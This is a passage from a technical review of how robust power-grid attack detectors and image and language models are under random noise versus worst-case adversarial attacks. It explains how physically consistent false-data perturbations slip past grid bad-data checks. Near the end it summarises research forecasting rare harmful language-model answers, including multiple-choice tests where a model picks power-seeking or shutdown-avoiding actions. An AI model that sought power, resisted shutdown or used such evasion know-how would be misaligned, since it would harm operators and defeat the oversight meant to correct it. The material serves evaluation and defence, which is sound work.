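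Most of this gain came from the defended model's clean score, which was 0.064 higher. The attack still lowered its score by 0.42, compared with 0.44 without the defence. Under attack it scored 0.110, well below the 0.415 for labelling every row an attack. A gradient-based attack left the defended model with 0.161, so testing with only gradient-based attacks would have made the defence look better than it was.

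Adversarial training appeared to do better, with a gain of 0.344 for the same model, but in eight of ten training runs the resulting classifier labeled nearly every row an attack. An attacker can do little to change the output of such a detector, but it is also of little use to an operator.

### Random noise in place of an attack

Some studies use random noise to represent the attacker. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence for neural networks that detect false data injection. The defence places random padding around the measurements so that a gradient-based attacker can't predict the network's exact input. The researchers tested it with three perturbations: random noise of varying strength, the single noise pattern that caused the most errors, and what they call iterative Gaussian noise.

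As Riya and colleagues describe them, none of the three tests uses the network's gradients. Choosing the worst of several noise patterns is a simple attack, but it searches far less efficiently than a gradient-based attack. The tests therefore can't show whether the padding stops the attacks it was designed for.

Za'ter and Hodge (2025), in *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks*, word their result more carefully, describing it as "an upper bound on the model's resilience to adversarial attacks". Their neural network estimates the voltages across a distribution grid from a few measurements. To simulate a cyberattack or faulty sensors, they added Gaussian noise and a constant bias to as many as 6% of the measurements, chosen at random. The network's error increased but stayed below that of the three other methods they tested.

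An attacker with the same freedom could do at least as much damage as the random changes, by copying the worst of them or finding something worse. If an attacker may alter 6 of 100 measurements, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six, even before choosing how much to alter each one. A few random draws are unlikely to include the most damaging choice.

The error measured under random changes is a lower bound on the worst-case error, so "upper bound" here does not mean the most harm an attack can do. Suppose random changes raise the average voltage error from 0.8% to 1.0%. An attacker with the same freedom can then cause an error of at least 1.0%, and the test sets no upper limit. The lower bound does not apply to an attacker who controls fewer meters or can make only smaller changes than the test did.

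The random test may also have favored the network. Za'ter and Hodge trained it to respect an approximate law for how voltage drops along a line, and they say this helped it reject inconsistent measurements. Random biases on scattered meters usually contradict nearby readings, whereas a capable attacker would choose changes that agree with one another.

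## Perturbations that obey the physics of the grid

Because the laws of power flow connect the readings on a grid, a altered reading can contradict others. The power entering a substation must match the power leaving it, so an attacker who lowers one reading has to adjust others. Otherwise the bad-data test may flag the change, even if the learned detector misses it.

### What the bad-data test can see

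In the linear model $z=Hv+e$, the test adds up the squared residuals in a statistic $J$. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the measurements. If $\delta$ and the rows of $H$ are scaled by each meter's expected noise, then

$$\mathbb E[J]=(m-n)+\delta^{\top}P\,\delta,$$

where $P$ is the matrix introduced earlier, which removes whatever the state estimate can absorb. If $\delta=Hc$ for some shift $c$ of the grid's state, the altered measurements are $H(v+c)+e$. A real grid in the state $v+c$ would produce exactly these readings. The estimate moves by $c$, the residual does not change, and $P\delta=0$. Such a perturbation is physically consistent.

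Independent noise has no preferred direction, so with $m$ measurements and $n$ state variables, on average a share $(m-n)/m$ of its power falls in directions the test can detect. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) identifies these directions in a model of the 118-node test grid with 186 measured line flows. In the linear model, the flow on a line times its reactance equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends, and these differences must add up to zero around any closed loop. The grid has 69 independent loops, so the test can detect noise in 69 of the 186 directions but not in the other 117. Other kinds of measurement add more checks. With 726 measurements and 235 state variables, the test can detect noise in 491 directions, or 68%.

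Ordinary noise tests can give a detector inputs that the bad-data test would already have flagged. In a 14-node grid with 82 measurements, 27 state variables and 1% meter noise, the mean of $J$ is 55, and a bad-data test with 1% false alarms has a threshold of about 82. Adding noise at 40 dB doubles the mean to 110 and sets off the alarm about nine times in ten. At 30 dB the mean is 605, so the test would flag the inputs unless the operator had raised the expected noise level.

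By the same arithmetic, a perturbation with an L2 length of four times the meter noise adds at most 16 to the mean of $J$. The test would flag it at most about 20% of the time on the 14-node grid and about 4% of the time on the 118-node grid. So an attacker hardly needs to satisfy the power-flow equations if the detector's margin is only a few times the meter noise. A perturbation of 1% or 2% on every channel is far too large to violate those equations undetected, even though it may look small beside the signal.

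In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that used only the residuals on a linear model of the 14-node grid. It caught 99% of attacks that altered values without regard to the grid's layout, but only 7% of attacks consistent with the layout, about the same as its false-alarm rate of 6%. With the full nonlinear equations, a consistent attack moved one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees and left the mean of $J$ at 43.6. Attackers who knew only part of the layout were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with one another.

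### Accurate detectors on two simulated grids

Islam and Shihavuddin also simulated false data injection on the 14-node and 118-node grids, with 82 and 726 measurements respectively. They ran each grid for 90 days in 15-minute steps, with loads that followed daily and weekly patterns and Gaussian meter noise of about 1%. Half of the 5,760 rows they kept for each grid contain a consistent attack that shifts up to half of the voltage angles, some by as little as 0.3 degrees. The detectors were far more accurate here than on the main data set, and the best classical and quantum models had macro-F1 scores between 0.988 and 0.997.

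The researchers then perturbed the rows either by changing each measurement separately or by changing the estimated state and recalculating all the measurements from it. The bad-data test flagged 100% of the rows whose measurements were changed separately, at every size tested, including those with only random noise added. It flagged 1.2% of the rows perturbed through the state on the smaller grid and 0.0% on the larger one, the same rates as for unperturbed rows. This confirms the simulation behaves as the theory predicts. It also means the standard attack in their main experiments, which ignores the power-flow equations, would raise an alarm on these grids regardless of the learned detector's output.

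Perturbation size was again a problem, because random noise of 0.5 standard deviations (SD) in each of the detector's eight inputs reduced the quantum-kernel model and all the nonlinear classical models to 0.333, the score for labelling every row an attack. An adversarial perturbation of that size could show little beyond sensitivity to noise, so Islam and Shihavuddin compared adversarial perturbations of 0.1 SD instead.

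For consistent perturbations, 0.1 SD is relative to the normal variation of each voltage magnitude and angle, so it is a different amount of change from 0.1 SD of a measurement or a detector input. A fair comparison therefore tests a consistent white-box attack against random consistent offsets with the same limit.

| Model | Clean macro-F1 (14-node, 118-node) | Attack, 14-node | Attack, 118-node | Random offsets, both grids |
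|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel | 0.988, 0.993 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.59 |
| Neural network | at least 0.988 on both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 to 0.59 |
| Variational quantum classifier | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.14 | up to 0.79 |

The range of 0.37 to 0.59 covers the first two models. The attack caused a larger loss than random offsets in both, but the offsets account for at least half of the total loss. The attack itself adds between 0.07 and 0.34. The RBF support vector machine scored about 0.333 under both the attack and the random offsets, so even 0.1 SD was too large to distinguish their effects on that model.

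A consistent offset added to a normal row has the same form as the false data injections that the detector is meant to find. An alarm on such a row is therefore arguably correct, but the evaluation counts it as a false alarm.

However, this objection can't explain the attack results. On balanced data, a detector that catches every attack has a macro-F1 of at least 0.333, however many false alarms it raises. If it flags every normal row and catches a share $r$ of the attacks, its macro-F1 is $r/(r+2)$. A score of 0.26 then means $r=0.70$, and $r$ must be lower if the detector classifies any normal rows correctly. The quantum-kernel model therefore missed at least about 30% of the attacks on each grid, and the neural network at least about 14%. The random offsets left scores above 0.333, which false alarms alone could produce.

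### What the physics takes away from an attacker

Physical constraints weakened transferred attacks much more than white-box attacks. At 0.5 SD, physically consistent perturbations computed on models with gradients stopped transferring to the tree-based models. At 0.1 SD, they transferred about a fifth as well as unconstrained perturbations on the smaller grid and a third as well on the larger one, although the two kinds of perturbation use different units. Attacks computed on XGBoost still transferred to the other tree models on the 118-node grid.

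Islam and Shihavuddin found a similar pattern on their main data set, which has no grid model. Each relay reports the three phase voltages and currents along with quantities calculated from them, so a check can recalculate those quantities and compare them with the reported values. With its false-alarm rate set to 1%, this check flagged every row of the original white-box attacks on the two kernel models, and every row with random noise of the same size. When the attacker changed one relay's phasors and recalculated everything that depended on them, the check flagged at most 0.8% of rows. Both kernel models still did worse than guessing, whichever of the four relays the attacker altered, but attacks transferred from a model with gradients to the tree models became no more effective than random noise.

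A utility could use this weak transfer as a defence. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, propose a changing pool of neural networks that decide together, and report up to 94.2% accuracy in detecting adversarial attacks. Accuracy rises above 99% when the operator also moderately changes the reactance of some power lines, because this alters $H$ and an attack built on the old $H$ is no longer consistent. The pool may help less if its members are too similar. When Islam and Shihavuddin altered all four relays together at 0.5 SD, attacks computed on one tree model lowered the macro-F1 of other tree models by 0.07 to 0.24 more than noise did, but lowered that of other kinds of model by at most 0.06 more.

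The geometry of subspaces suggests why white-box attacks still work when perturbations must obey the physics of the grid. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker confined to 27 random directions out of 82 needs a perturbation only 1.7 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, and for 235 out of 726 the factor is 1.8. Physically consistent directions probably suit the attacker better than random ones. Normal and falsified rows differ only along consistent directions, so a detector of stealthy attacks has to be sensitive to them.

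Hoque and colleagues also found that a detector can fail even when the perturbations are physically feasible. They trained a random forest on equal numbers of normal and consistently falsified rows from the linear 14-node model, then searched for state shifts that it would classify as normal. Macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. The forest would get this score if it labelled nearly every row as normal, but also if it flagged every row as an attack.

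On a different data set, which had no known grid layout, Hoque and colleagues edited the detector's input features directly, and macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.67. It fell to 0.34 when they also edited network-traffic features. They consider such attacks infeasible on a real grid and treat the results as bounds on the damage from realistic attacks. The bounds are reliable only if the search found the most damaging perturbation allowed, because a weak unrestricted attack can do less harm than a good feasible one.

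### Keeping the effect of the original attack

An attacker who falsifies grid data wants the operator to believe something untrue, for example that a line carries less power than it does. If the original attack shifts the estimated state by $c$ and a consistent perturbation adds a shift $d$, the operator's estimate shifts by $c+d$ in total. Choosing $d=-c$ would evade any detector, but it would also cancel the attack. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021) describes the same trade-off, noting that an attacker who pushes the state further from its true value runs a higher risk of detection.

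Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure called the change of attack intensity, which is close to 1 when the perturbation leaves the original attack largely intact. They report that existing studies generally find that attacks with higher evasion rates preserve less of the original effect. They also compare the fast gradient sign method on images and on a detector of false data injection. Its success on images rises quickly while the picture hardly changes, but on grid data it stays low as the perturbation grows, and the residual crosses the bad-data threshold before the method becomes effective. Attacks that include the grid's equations in their optimisation can get past both the detector and the bad-data test.

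Macro-F1 does not measure how much of an attack's effect remains. Suppose an attack shifts an angle by 4 degrees, and the perturbation that hides it reduces the shift to 1 degree. A test that scores only the detector's output counts this as a complete success for the attacker, although the perturbation has removed three quarters of the false shift.

One experiment by Hoque and colleagues required the attack to keep its intended effect. They fixed a false shift in a chosen state variable and let the attacker change the attack only in ways that preserved that shift, on a grid where some lines had no meters. The detector had a macro-F1 of 0.89 before the evasion but then caught only 26% of the attacks. Training on feasible attacks, including some that had evaded the detector, raised the detection rate to 53% and lowered the macro-F1 without evasion to 0.84. Evasion was therefore still possible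 under this constraint, at least in the linear model and for an attacker who could query the detector.

### Random noise in the consistent directions

For a detector that works alongside state estimation, the random-noise control should obey the same equations as the attack. A tester can build one as follows:

1. Estimate the state from the unaltered measurements.
2. Draw a random shift of the state, within the same limit as the attack.
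3. Recalculate how the measurements would change, and add that change to the original readings.
4. Check that the bad-data test flags these rows no more often than normal ones.
5. Run the frozen detector, and report false alarms and missed attacks separately.

Independent noise is still useful for representing meter error. But it is a poor control for a consistent attack, because on these grids only about a third of the noise power lies in the directions available to the attacker.

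Noise that is consistent with the grid's equations can still be unrealistic, because loads rise and fall in patterns and a grid in normal operation visits only a small part of the states that the equations allow. Hoque and colleagues found that six directions out of 27 were enough to describe normal states on their nonlinear 14-node grid, and eight out of 235 on the 118-node grid. When a single state variable of the smaller grid was shifted, on average 88% of the squared length of the shift fell outside the normal pattern. A check for such departures began to detect a false angle at about 0.36 degrees, although the bad-data test did not detect it. On the larger grid, the check caught only 48% of attacks that grew by 0.02 degrees per step.

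Independent random shifts of every voltage and angle would also mostly produce measurements outside the normal pattern, which may be why they did so much damage in the experiments of Islam and Shihavuddin. To estimate how often ordinary operation will cause false alarms, a tester should draw shifts that follow the usual variation in load.

The tester should also state which channels the attacker can change. In the linear model, shifting the angle at a node with three lines changes three line flows and the power injected at four nodes. If all seven quantities have meters, the attacker needs access to all seven. Higgins, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment for False Data Injection Attacks Considering Moving Target Defences* that an injection succeeds only if the attacker has access to the right combination of meters and coordinates the changes to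 them. The standard attack at 0.5 SD on Islam and Shihavuddin's main data moved 108 or 109 of the 128 channels by more than 0.1 SD on average. Few intruders would control that many channels, so a score from this attack may greatly overstate the damage that someone with access to one substation could do.

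## Random and worst-case tests of image and language models

Researchers who test image classifiers use separate benchmarks for average-case and worst-case robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used average-case benchmark made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to photographs from ImageNet. One is Gaussian noise, which can occur in poor light. The others include motion blur, fog, changed contrast and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, from 1 to 5, rather than a figure in decibels, which would mean little for fog or a lens out of focus.

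The noise in ImageNet-C is not perfectly white, because the benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Ford and colleagues found that this can affect the performance of a network trained on noise.

The tester runs a frozen classifier on all 75 versions of the images. If $E_{s,c}$ is its error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

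A network's error on each corruption is measured relative to that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, so that corruptions that are hard for every network do not dominate the average. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a later network, makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mCE is 76.7%, so much of its lead disappears on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative score that first subtracts each network's clean error. They found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet on this score. A noise test on a power-system detector needs the same correction, because a detector can score well at 30 dB just because its clean accuracy is high.

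Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do it to report it. Several of the power-quality studies described earlier would have been clearer if they had reported whether the classifiers were trained on the noise used to test them.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the worst-case counterpart, a public ranking of classifiers under attack. It scores each classifier with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth is Square, the query-based attack that did the most damage to the quantum-kernel detector. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the previous ones, so an image counts as an error if any attack succeeds. RobustBench ranks classifiers on corrupted images separately, by average accuracy.

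Each test fixes how much the attack may change an image. On CIFAR-10, the limit is either 8/255 of the range for each colour value or an L2 norm of 0.5 for the change to the whole image. These are very different tests, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74. On ImageNet, the limit is 4/255 per value.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table includes CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

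| Data and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean clean accuracy lost against a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

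The losses are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related network as the reference for about half of the models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the most robust model at 8/255 is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate under attack, compared with 66.6% under attack for the leader in early 2021.

Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any model that has zero gradients, uses random numbers when it classifies, or solves an optimisation problem for each input. Standard attacks often fail on such models even when the models are not robust. Random forest and XGBoost detectors have zero gradients almost everywhere, and smoothed classifiers use random noise, so none of them would qualify. For tree models, the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues is a better test.

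### Do the two rankings agree?

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet models on both kinds of test. One score was accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. The other was accuracy under two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, also divided by clean accuracy. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.01, so the two rankings were practically unrelated.

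This overall figure combines opposite patterns. Among convolutional networks, the models that did better on corrupted images tended to do worse under attack, while among transformers the two kinds of robustness rose together. When Hesse and colleagues used a pool similar to that of an earlier study, they found a correlation of 0.65, as they expected from that study. The strong agreement among Islam and Shihavuddin's eight detectors could likewise be specific to those eight.

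Adversarial training can move the two scores in opposite directions. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the same designs with and without it in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). The ImageNet-C score here is 100 minus the mCE, so higher is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | ImageNet-C score, ordinary training | ImageNet-C score, adversarial training |
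|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 70.1% | 40.4 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | 34.3 | 36.6 |

ViT-B, a transformer, is an exception. For the other models, lower clean accuracy explains part of the fall. Hesse and colleagues corrected for clean accuracy and found only a small difference across 11 pairs of models. The corruption score was 0.66 with ordinary training and 0.62 with adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance. The score under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.52. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce accuracy on clean and corrupted images alike, more than it makes models especially vulnerable to corruption.

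In a smaller study, *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four compact models on seven sets of medical images, with 50 images per class, and the best model depended on the test. ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on both clean and corrupted images. It kept 92% of its clean score under corruption but only 18% under projected gradient descent. ABMIL ranked third under corruption and first under projected gradient descent, where it kept 30% of its clean score. A hospital worried about blurred scans would pick ZACH-ViT, but would have little reason to trust either model against tampering.

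*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found the same separation between robustness to corruption and robustness to attack within one family of networks. As an internal layer became narrower, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% and clean accuracy also fell, while robustness to attack was low at every width.

### When the attack fails

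All the attack scores above are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. If an attack fails for a technical reason, the classifier looks more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. A defence might round its input, which leaves an attack without a useful gradient to follow, or add randomness that makes the gradient change from one run to the next. The paper shows that other attacks can get past such defences.

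The problem persists in recent evaluations. Hesse and colleagues tested 19 networks trained with A1, a recipe that trains for an unusually long time. Under their two attacks, these networks kept 47% of their clean accuracy, compared with 12% for the ordinary versions. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the longer training moved the decision boundary away from the data. But almost all of the apparent gain disappeared under AutoAttack, where the A1 networks kept 5% and the ordinary ones 3%.

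AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget than the two simpler attacks. Adversarially trained models kept 68% of their accuracy under AutoAttack and 52% under the simpler attacks, but AutoAttack is stronger and should have reduced their accuracy more if its budget had been the same or larger. A larger budget for AutoAttack is therefore unlikely to explain why the simpler attacks failed on the A1 networks. Hesse and colleagues also averaged the two simpler attacks, which adds to the error because a worst-case score should count an image as lost if either attack succeeds.

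They nevertheless prefer the simpler attacks, because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly every ordinary model to almost zero and leaves little to compare. That is a fair reason to use the simpler attacks for ranking ordinary models by how quickly they fail, but it does not justify calling any of those models robust.

Smaller failures can also change a ranking. The 2026 study *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists results for RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Eleven of the models were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent. A Wide-ResNet was more accurate than a small transformer under projected gradient descent (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

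Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop seven models that imitate the first stage of the visual cortex, because the models' altered gradients stopped the attack, AutoAttack, from working. Earlier work had reported that such models resist attacks better. Hoak and colleagues suspect that this work overestimated the models' resistance, but AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show whether it did.

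Many papers check for obfuscated gradients using a list of five warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass this checklist and still seem robust only because the attack failed. Their paper concerns defences that inject random noise into the network, so the warning is relevant to grid detectors that use noise as a defence.

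### Changes to text

Random and worst-case testing are still separate for models that take both images and text. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measures the effects of natural corruptions and treats adversarial attacks as a different subject. Its main finding is that these models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and resampling, which a test with added noise alone would miss.

With text, an average-case tester draws typing errors or paraphrases at random and counts how often the model fails. A worst-case tester searches for wording that makes it fail. Saber and colleagues did neither with their relay detectors, since they tried only three reworded prompts that they had chosen by hand.

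Random tests of image and language models follow the same logic as measurement-noise tests of power-system classifiers. The tester freezes the model and draws changes from a distribution, and the result applies to that distribution.

The size of a change is harder to define for text than for a voltage signal. A tester can use the mean square of the voltage to set the noise strength at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A sentence has no equivalent of signal power, and the number of edited characters is a poor substitute. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in "Is it safe to close the breaker?" adds only two characters but reverses the correct answer, while a complete paraphrase may leave the answer unchanged. A text perturbation budget therefore needs a rule about meaning as well as a limit on edits, and people can disagree about whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

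The formulas for Gaussian noise do not apply to text either. There is no straight line of intermediate sentences along which to measure a margin, so the flat-boundary formula cannot convert an error rate under random typing errors into a distance.

Saber's language-model detectors are unusual because their text input mixes current values with words. The researchers could set the noise on the currents in decibels, but the words have no such scale.

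Because text is discrete, a tester can sometimes check every allowed change. With 95 characters to choose from, a 200-character prompt has 18,800 variants with one character replaced. At the speed measured for DistilBERT, checking them all would take under two minutes and give the exact worst case $W(x)$ for that budget. With two replacements, there are about 176 million variants, which would take 11 days to check. With more replacements, the tester has to sample or search.

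### Rare failures at scale

Even without an attacker, a model that passes an average-case test may fail in use because it answers far more queries than the test contained. If each query fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p$ equal to 1 in 100,000, this gives:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
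| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A test with 1,000 queries would miss this failure 99 times out of 100, but a service with a million queries would almost certainly encounter it. The row for 300,000 queries applies the rule of three in reverse, since a failure with probability p per query has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/p queries.

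A relay detector that classifies a new window every 5 milliseconds makes a million decisions in 83 minutes and 17 million in a day. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 170 wrong answers a day. These errors would tend to cluster because neighbouring windows overlap. The relay could wait for several matching answers before acting, which would filter out isolated errors but give less protection against clustered ones.

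### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from small samples. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested. Their method uses the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. A query that gets a safe answer today may have a small probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

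$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The total can be high even when every $p_i$ is small, but the riskiest queries often contribute most of it. The method therefore extrapolates from the top of the distribution:

1. Measure $p_i$ for each query in a test set of a few hundred or a thousand.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
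4. Set $S$ to $1/n$ to predict the highest score among $n$ queries, which is $-(\ln n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It means every tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability $p$ of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 2% in 100,000 and 5% in a million.

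Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 differently worded requests for each substance, much like a very large paraphrase test. For efficiency, they mostly forecast the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could read directly from the tested model's output probabilities.

Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor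 of about 3,000.

Underestimating the risk is the error that matters more for safety, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether more than half of the answers to the riskiest query would contain the keyword.

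They also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was wrong by 0.05 on average. On the harder questions, where no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, the error was 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice on a written question may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

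An engineer could try the same extrapolation on a relay detector, replacing the elicitation probability with each waveform's error rate over noisy copies. The fit would require measured error rates above zero for the riskiest waveforms, and getting them may take a great many copies.

These forecasts still describe average-case behavior. They assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is no longer true when a person changes the wording after each refusal. The largest deployments in the experiments also had only about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues discuss searching for failures directly as an alternative, but note that a search can find a failure too rare ever to occur in normal use, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong kind of input. A one-in-a-trillion failure may be a false alarm for a model with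 no adversary, but it matters for a detector that somebody wants to fool, because the attacker needs to find it only once.
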